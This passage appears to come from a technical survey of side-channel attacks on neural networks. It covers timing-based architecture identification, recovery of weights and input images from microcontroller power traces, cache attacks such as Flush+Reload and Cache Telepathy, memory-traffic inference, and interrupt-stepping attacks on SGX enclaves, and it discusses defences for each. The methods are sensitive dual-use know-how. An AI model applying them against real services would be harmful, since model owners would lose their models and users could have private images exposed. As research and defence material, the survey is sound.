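An attacker who expects one of a few standard networks has an easier task, since they only have to match the measured time to one on a list. *Exploring Low Complexity Embedded Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Chatterjee, 2021) describes a test on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator that plugs into a USB port. The candidates were five ResNet networks with 18 to 152 layers and four VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers. The same experiment appeared in the conference paper *Time to Leak*.

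The attacker runs each candidate network 100 times on one device and estimates a smooth distribution of its running times. The attacker then picks the candidate whose distribution gives the highest density to a time measured on the victim's device. If there are several measurements, the attacker multiplies the densities for each candidate and picks the one with the highest product. The input images can be random noise because the attacker ignores the network's outputs.

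A single timing measurement identified the right network in 97% to 100% of trials on two other devices, compared with 11% for a random guess among nine candidates. Running times were similar whether the host computer was a Raspberry Pi, a laptop or a desktop. The test shows that timing profiles can transfer between devices of the same type. However, the method always chooses one of the nine candidates, so the test does not show that timing can reveal an unfamiliar architecture.

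In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) extended the list to 27 networks, including two vision transformers, and measured inference times remotely through API calls. They used timing only to shortlist candidate networks. Identifying the network from a shorter list takes fewer queries, so the service is less likely to notice excessive queries and suspend the attacker's access.

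The attacker then submits adversarial examples to pick one architecture from the shortlist, because networks with different architectures tend to make different mistakes on the same picture. Shukla and colleagues trained ten versions of each architecture with different weights, recorded the networks' top five classes for each picture, and compared the target's answers with these records. The full attack, which combines timing with adversarial examples, identified the architecture with 88.8% accuracy in fewer than 20 queries. That figure doesn't measure how well timing alone would work.

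### What disturbs the measurement over a network

Duddu and colleagues timed their networks locally. Their timer counted only the processor time used by the network's own process, so delays caused by other programs did not affect it. A remote attacker sees the whole delay between question and answer. They model this as

response time = a × processing time + network time + jitter

where a is a scaling factor and jitter is the random part of the delay. They did not test the attack in this setting.

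The running times of Duddu and colleagues' standard VGG16 and VGG19 differed by 167 milliseconds, which would be easy to detect over most connections. Faster hardware narrows the gap. *MDInference* (2020) reports that a large image classifier took more than five seconds on mobile devices and 113 milliseconds on a server with a graphics processor. If a server ran the two VGG networks 50 times faster than Duddu and colleagues' processor, their running times would differ by about 3.3 milliseconds. With a jitter of 20 milliseconds, averaging 400 queries would reduce the random error to one millisecond, small enough to tell the networks apart.

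Network jitter is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a patient attacker. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites web attacks that distinguish delays only 200 microseconds apart. It also describes a method that avoids timing by sending two requests together and observing which answer returns first. But that method compares two requests to the same server, while an attacker estimating depth usually has to compare the server's running time with those of networks timed elsewhere. *FeatureBleed* (2026), whose attack relies on running times that vary with the data, reports that gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles remain usable remotely.

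Consistent errors are a bigger problem, since averaging does not remove them. If the attacker underestimates the fixed network time by five milliseconds, every estimate of the processing time will be five milliseconds too high. The size of the problem depends on the service. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2019) found that processing on the server can take up more of the response time than the network does.

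The server itself can also change the processing time:

- **Load and startup.** *Characterizing the Deep Neural Networks Inference Performance of Mobile Applications* (2019) notes that an overloaded server takes longer to respond, and distinguishes a cold start, when the server must load the model before using it, from a request to a model already in memory.
- **Batching.** A server may wait for several users' pictures and process them together. The delay then depends partly on how many other people are using the service.
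- **Scheduling.** *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) lists variation in how graphics processors start and schedule their work. Its claim that such noise drowns out timing leaks concerns much smaller effects in caches and processor cycles, not the difference between two whole networks.
- **Compiler optimisation.** A compiler can merge a convolution with the activation function after it, which removes a step and its overhead. It can also choose a faster algorithm. One method for 3×3 kernels uses 16 multiplications where the direct calculation needs 36, so the same architecture can have very different running times.

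The most detailed recent test of depth estimation concerns language models. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, approximate the time to process a long text as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the depth, ℓ is the length of the text, d is the width of the layers, β reflects the speed of the system and α is a fixed delay. Depth and width appear only as a product, so timing cannot separate them here either. The attacker first estimates the width from the probabilities the model returns, then solves for the depth. A convolutional network is more sensitive to a wrong width, because the multiplications in a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels grow with the square of that number. Overestimating the width by 41% would halve the estimated depth.

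The depth estimates were rough even under favourable conditions, with Ellis and colleagues sending one request at a time and repeating each text length 100 times. For models with at least three billion parameters, the average error in depth was about 50%, though it was only 16% for one model with 28 layers. For smaller models it often exceeded 100%. Sending more queries barely improved the results for the larger models, which suggests that most of the error came from the approximation rather than random noise. One family of models needed a different β because some of its layers process long texts more efficiently.

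The average error stayed at about 50% even when Ellis and colleagues learned the relation on one type of Nvidia graphics processor and attacked models on another. They corrected for the difference in speed by timing other models on the target's hardware, which an outside attacker may not be able to do. They did not test the attack across varied serving environments.

Ellis and colleagues can vary the length of the text and measure how quickly the running time grows, which does not depend on the fixed delay α. An attacker usually cannot do this with an image classifier, because many classifiers resize every picture to the same dimensions before processing it. The amount of work then stays constant, and the attacker has to estimate the fixed delay some other way.

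## Can timing expose weights or a user's image?

The estimates in the last section assumed that every multiplication takes the same time. On many processors this is only roughly true, because how long an operation takes can depend on its inputs. In a neural network, those inputs are weights, pixels or values computed from them, so timing differences can reveal something about the weights or the image.

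How much an attacker can learn depends on what they can time. If they can time only the network's whole run on a picture, and can tell only three running times apart, one measurement gives at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. An uncompressed colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits, so the total time may suggest the picture's class but isn't enough to reconstruct the picture. An attacker who can time each multiplication separately gets thousands of measurements per picture, and researchers have reconstructed whole images that way.

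### Why some numbers take longer than others

One cause is a branch, a point where a program does different things depending on a condition. Programmers often write ReLU as a branch:

if z < 0, replace z with 0; otherwise keep z

The two cases run different instructions and can take different times, so an attacker who times this step learns whether z was positive or negative. That can be enough to find a weight. If only one input x is non-zero, then z = wx + b, where w is its weight and b is the bias. The attacker raises x step by step until the timing changes. At that point z is close to zero, so w ≈ −b/x.

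Running time can also depend on how many zeros are involved, because some hardware and software saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. However, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary routines for multiplying full matrices on graphics processors generally do not skip zeros.

Arithmetic on very small numbers can also be slow. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a sign, a mantissa between 1 and 2, and a power of two. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number of this form is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Non-zero numbers closer to zero are called subnormal and need special handling, which is much slower on some processors. Suppose an attacker lowers an input x and finds that multiplying it by a secret weight becomes slow at x₀. The weight's size is then about 2⁻¹²⁶/x₀. Gongye, Fei and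 Wahl (2020), in *Reverse-engineering deep neural networks using floating-point timing side-channels*, set out to recover a network's weights and biases from the timing of floating-point operations. However, the non-zero pixels in an ordinary 8-bit picture are all far larger than 10⁻³⁸, so a service that accepts only such pictures would prevent the simple version of this search.

Chip makers have been slow to offer protection for floating-point code. *Data Dependent Instruction Timing Channels*, a summary of research on the problem, describes a setting in ARM's version 8.4 processor design that makes some instructions take the same time whatever values they process. The setting did not yet cover floating-point instructions. The same research led Apple to disable certain image filters in its Safari browser for content from other websites, because the filters' timing could leak that content.

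### Recovering weights from a microcontroller

The most complete demonstration is *Leaky Nets*, in which Maji and colleagues recovered both weights and input images. They used three small processors: the 8-bit ATmega328P used in the Arduino Uno, the 32-bit ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom 32-bit RISC-V chip. None has floating-point hardware, so software carries out each floating-point multiplication as a series of integer operations.

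The attacker needs physical access to the chip, because the total running time is not enough. The researchers placed a small resistor in the chip's power supply line and recorded the current 250 million times a second. Multiplications, additions and ReLU steps each produce recognisable peaks, so the power trace shows how long each operation takes. The researchers made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker already knew the architecture. They also kept the chip's other components inactive and used a trigger signal to mark the start and end of the computation. To recover weights, the attacker also chooses the inputs, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary picture.

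The attack on floating-point weights combines two measurements. On the ATmega328P, the time for a multiplication depends on the mantissas of the two numbers but not on their exponents, the powers of two. The researchers built a table of times for 128 input mantissas multiplied by each of 128 weight mantissas. Every weight mantissa had a different pattern of times, so an attacker can identify an unknown one by finding the closest match in the table. Using 128 mantissas instead of all possible ones introduces an error of less than 1%.

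The second measurement uses ReLU's timing to find the exponents. In one example, a unit has a weight of 0.2598 and a bias of −50.90. With all other inputs at zero, the sum is −0.25 when the input is 195 and +0.01 when it is 196, so the ReLU time changes at 196. For another weight, it changes at 173, so that weight is about 196/173 = 1.13 times as large as the first. Because the attacker already knows both mantissas, this rough ratio is enough to determine the difference between the exponents.

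Some weights never produce a change, because they have the same sign as the bias or are too small to outweigh it. For these, the attacker sets the input for a known weight to 255, which pushes the sum to the other side of zero, and varies the unknown weight's input again. If a weight still produces no change, the attacker holds its input at 255 and varies the known weight's input instead.

These steps give the weights relative to one another, but not their overall scale. In the example, all the recovered weights are four times too large. Maji and colleagues point out that this does not change which class scores highest, since ReLU carries a positive factor through unchanged. But if all the logits in the earlier three-person example were four times as large, the top score would rise from 0.867 to more than 0.999. Maji and colleagues also note that softmax and some other functions leak more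 through their timing than ReLU does, which could reveal the missing scale.

Simpler number formats are easier to attack. In a fixed-point network, where weights and biases are small integers, only certain combinations fit the observed changes. With a bias of 108, for example, the sum changes sign at inputs of 108, 36 and 16 for weights of −1, −3 and −7. The attacker looks for a bias that fits all the observed values, and takes more measurements if several do. In a binary network, every weight is +1 or −1. The program negates the input for a weight of −1, which takes extra time, so the attacker can read all the weights directly from the trace.

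Maji and colleagues tested the full method on a two-layer perceptron that recognises handwritten digits. They recovered every weight and bias to within 1% in the floating-point version and exactly in the other two versions. The attack works through a network layer by layer, and convolutional layers use the same arithmetic, but this test does not show how well the attack would work on a deep convolutional network.

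### Rebuilding the picture

An attacker trying to recover a user's picture cannot choose the inputs, but the first layer multiplies each pixel by many different weights. The attacker can therefore also use the table of multiplication times in reverse, to identify a pixel's mantissa from its pattern of times.

The exponent comes from an earlier step, when the software converts each pixel from an integer to a floating-point number. On the ATmega328P, the software divides the pixel value by 128, then doubles the result until it is at least 1. A value of 200 needs no doublings, while a value of 3 needs six. The number of doublings gives the exponent, which together with the mantissa gives the pixel's exact brightness.

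A second method applies when the software divides each pixel by 255 before classification. The division computes the quotient one bit at a time and subtracts only when the bit is 1. Each subtraction adds a second peak to the power trace, so the attacker can read the quotient bit by bit. This is simple power analysis, in which an attacker reads a secret directly from the shape of a trace without statistics over many runs.

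Both methods recovered the test pictures exactly, including photographs of a car, a dog, a horse and a ship. A third method, for networks that skip zeros, distinguishes only zero pixels from non-zero ones. It reproduces a white digit on a black background reasonably well but cannot recover an ordinary photograph. Dong and colleagues had already recovered inputs from the timing of floating-point multiplication in 2019, but according to Maji and colleagues, that demonstration covered only handwritten digits.

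The results depended heavily on the processor:

| Processor | Timing leak needed for weight recovery | Picture from floating-point arithmetic | Picture from division by 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | Yes | Exact | Exact |
| ARM Cortex-M0+ | Yes | Difficult | Possible |
| Custom RISC-V | Yes | Difficult | Prevented by constant-time hardware |

On the Cortex-M0+, the time taken to convert an integer to floating point reveals almost nothing, and multiplication times vary less than on the ATmega328P. On the RISC-V chip, conversion takes constant time and hardware division always takes 32 cycles. Whether a program's timing exposes a user's picture can therefore depend on the chip it runs on.

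Maji and colleagues also measured how removing the leaks affected storage and speed. Their main change was to give all the weights in a layer the same exponent, which turns floating-point arithmetic into integer arithmetic. This reduced the storage for weights by a quarter. On the ATmega328P, each multiplication took about twice as long, but additions became simpler, so the time for a series of 25 multiplications and additions rose by 25%, from 6,828 cycles to 8,541. On the two 32-bit processors, the same series became faster. Constant-time ReLU was slower than ordinary ReLU for fixed-point numbers but faster for floating-point numbers. Rescaling the first layer's parameters made the division by 255 unnecessary.

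These changes remove the timing leak but not the power leak. Maji and colleagues still recovered the sign and size of a weight from the protected multiplication using correlation power analysis. The timing attack requires observing individual operations, which they expect to be very difficult on accelerators that perform many operations at once.

### Finding zero weights on a server

A server processor can leak values even though it performs many multiplications at once. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) studied Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in recent Xeon processors that multiplies blocks of numbers. A series of 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when the numbers contained no zeros, 45,953 when half were zeros and 38,747 when all were.

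The attacker in this study runs a program without special privileges on the same server as the target network. The program submits chosen inputs and times the replies. The attack does not require the network's scores or labels, or a cache shared with the target.

The attack works because a non-zero input adds to the running time only if its weight is also non-zero. The attacker submits a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then the opposite pattern. If the running times differ enough, the attacker records which inputs were non-zero in the slower pattern. After many rounds, an input with a zero weight has been non-zero in about half of the recorded patterns, while an input with a non-zero weight has been non-zero in more than half, because it helped make those patterns slower.

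In a one-layer network with 64 weights, the attack correctly identified 60% of the weights as zero or non-zero after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. It did not recover the size or sign of any non-zero weight, so it obtained only one bit per weight, at 76.8 bits an hour. At that rate, a million weights would take about a year and a half. In a deeper network, the attacker also directly controls only the first layer's inputs. Knowing which weights are zero also reveals little about a network with hardly any zero weights. Most networks have few unless the owner has removed unimportant weights or rounded small ones to zero.

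The timing differences are large enough to measure only when the AMX unit has been idle. Keeping the unit active would prevent the attack but use 2.6% to 12.3% more power. Dizani and colleagues also confirmed that AMX is not vulnerable to the floating-point timing attack by Gongye and colleagues.

### Guessing the class from the total time

A user's picture can also affect the total running time of an ordinary convolutional network. In *Whispering MLaaS*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2023) traced one such effect to max pooling in PyTorch, a neural network library. Code that finds a maximum typically compares each value with the largest so far and replaces the stored maximum if the new value is larger. If the values in a window arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the stored maximum changes four times, but in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 it changes only once. Pictures of different classes produce different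 feature maps, so the network's average running time can differ between classes.

The researchers timed a small convolutional network on pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They compared the average times for every pair of classes and counted how many pairs clearly differed.

| Processor | CIFAR-10 pairs told apart | CIFAR-100 pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
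| Intel Xeon | 42 of 45 | 4,222 of 4,950 |
| Intel i7 | 37 of 45 | 3,265 of 4,950 |

These counts overstate the leak from a single picture. Two classes counted as different if the t-statistic, the difference between their average times divided by its standard error, was above 4.5 or below −4.5. With enough measurements, a tiny difference passes this test. With 10,000 timings per class, the averages need to differ by only 6.4% of the standard deviation. An attacker who had to choose between two such classes from one timing would be right only about 51% of the time. The test also treats repeated timings of the same picture as separate evidence, so some differences may reflect the particular pictures chosen.

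Shukla and colleagues attack an individual user by training a small neural network to predict the class of the user's picture from the inference time. They train it on labelled pictures similar to the target model's training data. An earlier version of the work, *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks using Timing* (2022), assumes that the attacker and victim share a server and a model, and that the attacker can observe the victim's inference time. The attacker can time their own pictures repeatedly, but a user usually submits a picture only once, so the attacker can't average out the noise. Shukla and colleagues propose a constant-time version of max pooling that removes the leak without affecting accuracy.

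### Networks that stop early

Adaptive neural networks adjust the amount of computation to the input, so their running time varies by design. An early-exit network, for example, has extra classifiers partway through and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough, which means easy pictures take less time. Other adaptive networks skip layers or switch between a small model and a large one.

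*Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) shows how response time can reveal private information. One example is a version of AlexNet with three exits that classifies photographs of skin moles as benign or malignant. An attacker who cannot decrypt the traffic between a patient and the service can still time the reply, and a fast reply makes it much more likely that the mole is benign.

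The attacker submits labelled pictures to the service, records how long each takes, and trains a small neural network to predict the label, or another sensitive attribute, from the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture or weights, but does need pictures from the same distribution as the training data. The attacker must also be on the same network as the victim and know when the victim submits a picture, and the server must process pictures one at a time.

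Across six types of adaptive network and four datasets, timing increased the chance of a correct guess by a factor of up to 9.89. With ten equally common classes, that factor would raise the chance from 10% to about 99%, but with a hundred it would raise it only from 1% to about 10%. The leak disappears if the exit a picture takes is unrelated to the attribute. In *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026), the same researchers stress that not all adaptive networks are vulnerable, and they consider an attacker who can influence the network's training.

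Making both paths take equally long may not be enough. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that Intel's AMX unit switches off in stages when idle and takes time to switch back on. One multiplication took about 50 cycles if the unit had just been in use, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer breaks. An attacker can therefore time their own multiplication to tell how recently another program used the unit.

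The researchers tested this on a six-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, with one early exit. The short and long paths took essentially the same total time, so an ordinary timing attack would have failed. The attacker's program ran on the same processor core and timed its own AMX multiplication after the network had finished. Over 20,000 trials, it was 99.72% accurate in detecting whether the network had stopped early. The signal weakened when the early exit skipped fewer layers.

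The timing reveals one decision inside the network, not its weights or the user's image. An attacker can learn more only if that decision is related to something private. For example, networks tend to be more confident about their training examples, so they may stop earlier on them. Kalyanapu and colleagues used this for membership inference with 81% accuracy, but on a Transformer rather than a convolutional network. The attack correctly identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

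Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants of the attack. Keeping the AMX unit always awake removes the timing differences but uses up to 12% more power. Keeping it in its deepest sleep state between uses requires no extra power but makes programs up to 35% slower.

### When the picture's shape sets the running time

The largest timing differences come from models that do more computation for some picture shapes than for others. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied vision-language models running on ordinary computers. These models answer questions about pictures by combining an image encoder, typically a Transformer, with a language model, so they are not plain convolutional classifiers. Several recent ones divide a picture into tiles according to its shape and add a reduced version of the whole. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, processes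 three images for a portrait picture and five for a square one.

On an Intel desktop processor, portrait pictures took about 48 seconds to process and square ones about 110, or 2.3 times as long. On a faster AMD processor, the ratio was 1.6. The processing times for the two shapes never overlapped, and an unprivileged program on the same computer could measure the difference without special tools.

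The picture's content had almost no effect on the running time. Among square pictures of the same size, average times ranged from 107.4 seconds for random noise to 110.5 seconds for imitation X-rays. Hadad and Guri consider this difference of less than 3% indistinguishable from normal variation. All the pictures were synthetic, with 250 in each category. To separate documents from X-rays of the same shape, the attack also needed measurements of cache activity.

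Processing every picture as if it were square would hide its shape, but portrait pictures would take about 126% longer. An older model, LLaVA v1.5, resizes every picture to the same square, and its running time barely changed with the picture's original shape. Many convolutional classifiers avoid this leak in the same way.

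## What can an attacker on the same machine learn?

A program on the same machine as the target network can observe a run as it happens, because the two share hardware such as the processor's cache or a graphics processor. Researchers have used such observations to work out which library functions a network calls and how often. When they could also observe memory traffic, they worked out how much data each layer reads and writes. These observations reveal far more about the architecture than the total running time does, but they rarely reveal weights or pictures.

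### Watching library functions in the cache

A cache stores instructions and data in small units called lines, and reading a line from the cache is much faster than fetching it from main memory. Two techniques use this difference in speed.

Flush+Reload works when the attacker and the target share memory, such as a single copy of a software library. The attacker clears the line holding a chosen function from the cache, waits, and then times reading that line. If the read is fast, the target has run the function since the line was cleared. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker puts their own data in the part of the cache that the function would occupy, waits, and then times reading the data back. A slow read means that the target has displaced the attacker's data.

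In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) used Flush+Reload in an attack named DeepRecon. They found functions in the neural network library TensorFlow that each correspond to one kind of operation, such as a convolution, a ReLU step or max pooling. Another function runs once per query, so the attacker can tell one run from the next. The attacker does not have to submit any pictures and can wait for someone else to use the network.

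The attack produced nearly correct counts from a single run. ResNet50 has 53 convolutional layers and 49 ReLU steps, and the attack's counts averaged 54.7 and 48.9 across ten separate runs. The errors followed no pattern, but an attacker who knows how such networks are built can correct many of them. For example, ResNet50 consists of blocks with three or four convolutional layers, so a rough sequence of calls is enough to recognise each block.

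Hong and colleagues also trained decision trees to identify the network from the counts, choosing among 13 well-known designs. They report 100% accuracy for the best tree. The average over all test rounds was 90%, or 99% for identifying only the family, such as VGG or ResNet.

These counts do not include the dimensions of the layers, so *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) calls such attacks very coarse-grained. The counts also contain nothing about the weights or the picture. Hong and colleagues varied both, checked which code ran, and found that TensorFlow carried out its matrix multiplications the same way whatever the values.

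### From function calls to layer dimensions

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) recovered dimensions by watching the matrix multiplications. Many libraries compute a convolution by multiplying two matrices. One has a row for each filter, and the other has a column for each patch of the input that the filters cover. For the earlier example layer, with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 32×32 map, the first matrix is 64 by 576 and the second is 576 by 1,024. Multiplying them takes 64 × 576 × 1,024 = 37,748,736 multiplications, the same total as before. Running time reveals at most this product, whereas *Cache Telepathy* looks for the three factors separately.

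The first matrix has 64 rows, one for each filter. Dividing its 576 columns by the 64 channels of the previous layer gives 9, so the filters are 3×3. The second matrix has 1,024 columns, one for each position on a 32×32 map.

The attacker finds the factors by relying on how fast libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The attacker counts calls to three functions, two that copy blocks into place and one that multiplies them. OpenBLAS is open source, so its block sizes are public. Yan and colleagues found the block sizes for Intel's closed-source MKL by enlarging a matrix until the number of calls went up.

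OpenBLAS splits what is left at the end of a matrix evenly between the last two blocks. With blocks of 500 rows, a matrix of 2,100 rows becomes three blocks of 500 and two of 300. The attacker counts five blocks, sees that the last takes 60% as long as a full one, and calculates

3 × 500 + 2 × 0.6 × 500 = 2,100

The attack gives only a range for a dimension less than twice the block size, because there is no full block for comparison. The attacker has to narrow that range using the rules of network design. In ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues measured 3,072 positions in one group of layers but could place the next group only between 524 and 1,536. Shrinking a map divides its number of positions by the square of a whole number. Dividing 3,072 by 4 gives 768, which is in the range, but dividing by 9 gives 341, which is too small, so the network must halve the width and height at this point. The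 true number of positions was 784.

The attacker can also learn from the time between multiplications. Some networks have shortcuts, which add the output of an early layer to that of a later one. The attacker can find where a shortcut ends because the addition causes an unusually long gap, and where it starts because the two outputs must have the same dimensions.

Yan and colleagues measured success by how many architectures an attacker would still have to consider:

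| Network | Before the attack | After, with OpenBLAS | After, with MKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | More than 4 × 10³⁵ | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | More than 5.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 6,144 |

The attack cannot distinguish a pooling layer from a convolution that skips positions, so the number of candidates doubles at each place where the feature map shrinks. Four such places would account for all 16 candidates for VGG-16.

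The number of possible architectures before the attack depends heavily on how one counts them. The 2020 version of the paper by Yan and colleagues starts from 5.4 × 10¹² architectures for VGG-16 instead of 4 × 10³⁵, and ends with the same 16. The 2018 version allowed 352 combinations of filter number and filter size for each convolutional layer. Since 352⁵ is 5.4 × 10¹², the later figure seems to count one layer for each of VGG-16's five blocks of similar layers. Both figures also include every combination, though a real attacker would try well-known designs first. The number of candidates left after the attack is therefore the more useful result.

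Cache Telepathy works only on processors and libraries that compute convolutions in this way. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) says that recent Intel server processors also organise their shared cache differently, which makes attacks through it less effective. *GANRED* (Liu and Srivastava, 2020) tries to remove the remaining ambiguity and claims to find the exact structure with Prime+Probe. The attacker compares the target's cache trace with those of candidate first layers, keeps the candidate that matches, and repeats this for each following layer, so the work grows only linearly with the number of layers. According to *DNN Latency Sequencing*, the attack fails if the target uses a setting that is not on the attacker's list.

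### Layer equations from memory traffic

An accelerator, a chip designed for neural networks, often has too little memory of its own to hold a whole layer's data, so it writes each layer's output to external memory and reads it back as the input to the next. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that an attacker who can watch this traffic can infer the network's architecture even if the chip encrypts the data, because the encryption leaves the memory addresses visible.

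When the chip writes to a region of memory and then reads from it, one layer has ended and the next has begun. Regions that the chip reads but never writes during the run hold the weights. The size of each region tells the attacker how many values it holds. If maps and filters are square and the biases are left out, the three counts for a convolutional layer are

input values = W_in² × D_in

output values = W_out² × D_out

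weights = F² × D_in × D_out

W is the width of a map, D the number of channels and F the width of a filter.

Suppose the attacker counts 3,072 input values, 16,384 output values and 432 weights. The attacker submitted a 32×32 colour picture, so D_in is 3, and the last equation becomes F² × D_out = 144. Each possible output shape then requires a particular filter width:

| Output shape | F² = 144 / D_out | Filter width | Possible? |
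|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16×64 | 2.25 | 1.5 | No, the width is not a whole number |
| 32×32×16 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| 64×64×4 | 36 | 6 | No, the output is too wide |
| 128×128×1 | 144 | 12 | No, the output is too wide |

Outputs of 8×8×256 or smaller would need a filter less than one value wide. To see why the last two rows fail, consider the formula for the output width,

W_out = (W_in + 2p − F) / s + 1

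Here p is the padding, the number of blank pixels added on each side, and s is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The widest output comes from a stride of 1 and the most padding that still leaves every filter position touching the picture. For a filter of width 6, that is five pixels of padding and an output width of 32 + 10 − 6 + 1 = 37, which is short of 64. A filter of width 12 gives at most 43. A 3×3 filter with one pixel of padding gives exactly 32, so the layer must produce a 32×32×16 output.

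The attacker can then repeat the calculation for the next layer, whose input is this output. Often several solutions fit, particularly if the chip pools a layer's output before writing it. The attacker can rule some out by timing each layer, since the time should be roughly proportional to the number of multiplications. Hua, Zhang and Suh also trained the remaining candidates briefly and compared their accuracy. For the SqueezeNet network, three passes through the training data showed clear differences between candidates, compared with the around 70 passes its designers had used.

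Memory traffic can also reveal information about the weights if the chip saves space by not writing zeros. As with the timing of ReLU, the input value at which an output changes from zero to non-zero gives the ratio between a weight and the bias.

This attack requires the attacker to observe more than a cache attack does. Yan and colleagues point out that the attacker must see the address and type of every memory access, and Hong and colleagues consider physical access to the hardware necessary. An ordinary customer of a shared server would not be able to observe this much.

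### Sharing a graphics processor

When several customers share a graphics processor, it may switch between their jobs, running each for a short time. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack named Leaky DNN that uses these switches. The job that has just stopped leaves traces in the processor's state and affects how long the switch takes. By running a job that measures these delays, an attacker can recover the types and dimensions of the target network's layers.

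In another attack, DeepSniffer, the attacker records measurements from known networks and trains a model to infer a network's sequence of layers from such measurements. Park and colleagues list the sources of these measurements as electromagnetic emissions and traffic between chips, so this attack also needs more than an account on a shared machine.

Learned attacks of this kind can fail when the target's software changes. For example, if a compiler has merged a convolution with the operations after it, the attacker sees one step where the training examples had several. In *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that earlier learned attacks did not work on networks optimised in this way, and they present a new attack designed for such networks.

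Weights are harder for an attacker on any shared machine to recover. Rakin writes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel lets an attacker reliably recover the weights of large modern networks. He suggests that attackers could instead recover coarser information, such as the signs of the weights or how many are zero, and combine it with training.

### Timing a network one instruction at a time

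An owner who does not trust the machine can run the network in an enclave, which the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. Flush+Reload does not work against enclaves in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) because they cannot share memory pages with other programs. Park and colleagues found another way to recover the architecture of a network inside an SGX enclave.

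The attacker in Park and colleagues' study controls the operating system and can therefore interrupt the enclave at will. A tool called SGX-Step sets a timer so that an interrupt arrives after almost every instruction. The attacker records the time between resuming the enclave and its next exit, and repeats this until the network has finished. This produces about four million measurements, on average, for the networks they tested with the Darknet library. The attacker needs no physical access, but must be able to start the network repeatedly and must know which library and version it uses.

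A single timing measurement reveals little, because many instructions take about the same time and the measurements are noisy. Sometimes two instructions, or none, run between interrupts. Park and colleagues therefore averaged 50 recordings of each target. They aligned the recordings using the operating system's record of which memory page the enclave was accessing. They then recovered the architecture in two stages.

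For the first stage, Park and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of 300 randomly generated models to label each instruction with the function it belonged to. Removing repeated labels leaves a short list of functions for each layer. The attacker looks up this list in a table of known layers and takes the closest match if the list contains errors. The attacker can also learn some settings at this stage, because Darknet calls the function that rearranges patches into a matrix only when the filter is larger than 1×1, and each activation function follows its own path.

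The second stage counts repetitions within functions. It divides each function into basic blocks (runs of instructions without a branch) and uses a statistical model of the possible paths to find the sequence of blocks that best fits the measured times. For example, if the function that adds biases runs its inner loop three times, the fully connected layer has three outputs. Other settings follow from the formula for the output width. A 3×3 filter that keeps a map 32 wide must have a stride of 1 and one pixel of padding, since the next whole-number solution would need 32 pixels of padding.

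Park and colleagues tested the method on 100 random networks in each of three libraries. The attack found the right number of layers every time. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Property | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filters | 96 | 89 | 83 |
| Filter size | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| Width of a convolution's output | 99 | 88 | 88 |
| Padding | 96 | 88 | 83 |
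| Outputs of a fully connected layer | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Size of the max-pooling window | 71 | 58 | 72 |
| Average over all parts of the architecture | 97.3 | 96.4 | 93.6 |

The averages in the last row, such as 97% for Darknet, give the share of each network's layer types and settings that the attack got right, not the share of networks it recovered completely. For individual networks, this share fell as low as 75% in Darknet and 65.5% in ONNX Runtime. The attack had the most trouble with max pooling. In Darknet, only one function reveals the size of the pooling window, whereas most other settings can be inferred from several functions, so errors in the window size are harder to correct.

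The random test networks came from the same 24 layer patterns as the training networks, which favours the attack. On two networks from outside those patterns, the attack did slightly worse but still gave useful results. For VGG-7, it recovered every setting except one activation function. For LeNet, which has only two convolutional layers, it identified the layer types but got settings wrong in one convolutional layer and one pooling layer.

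All of these networks are small, and Park and colleagues did not report results for one as large as ResNet-50. Even if each instruction performed eight multiplications, stepping through the single convolutional layer in the earlier example would take about 4.7 million interrupts, more than it took on average to record a whole network in the Darknet test. Park and colleagues also used a desktop processor and reduced noise by reserving a core for the enclave and fixing the clock speed, though an attacker who controls the operating system could do the same.

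### What an enclave promises to protect

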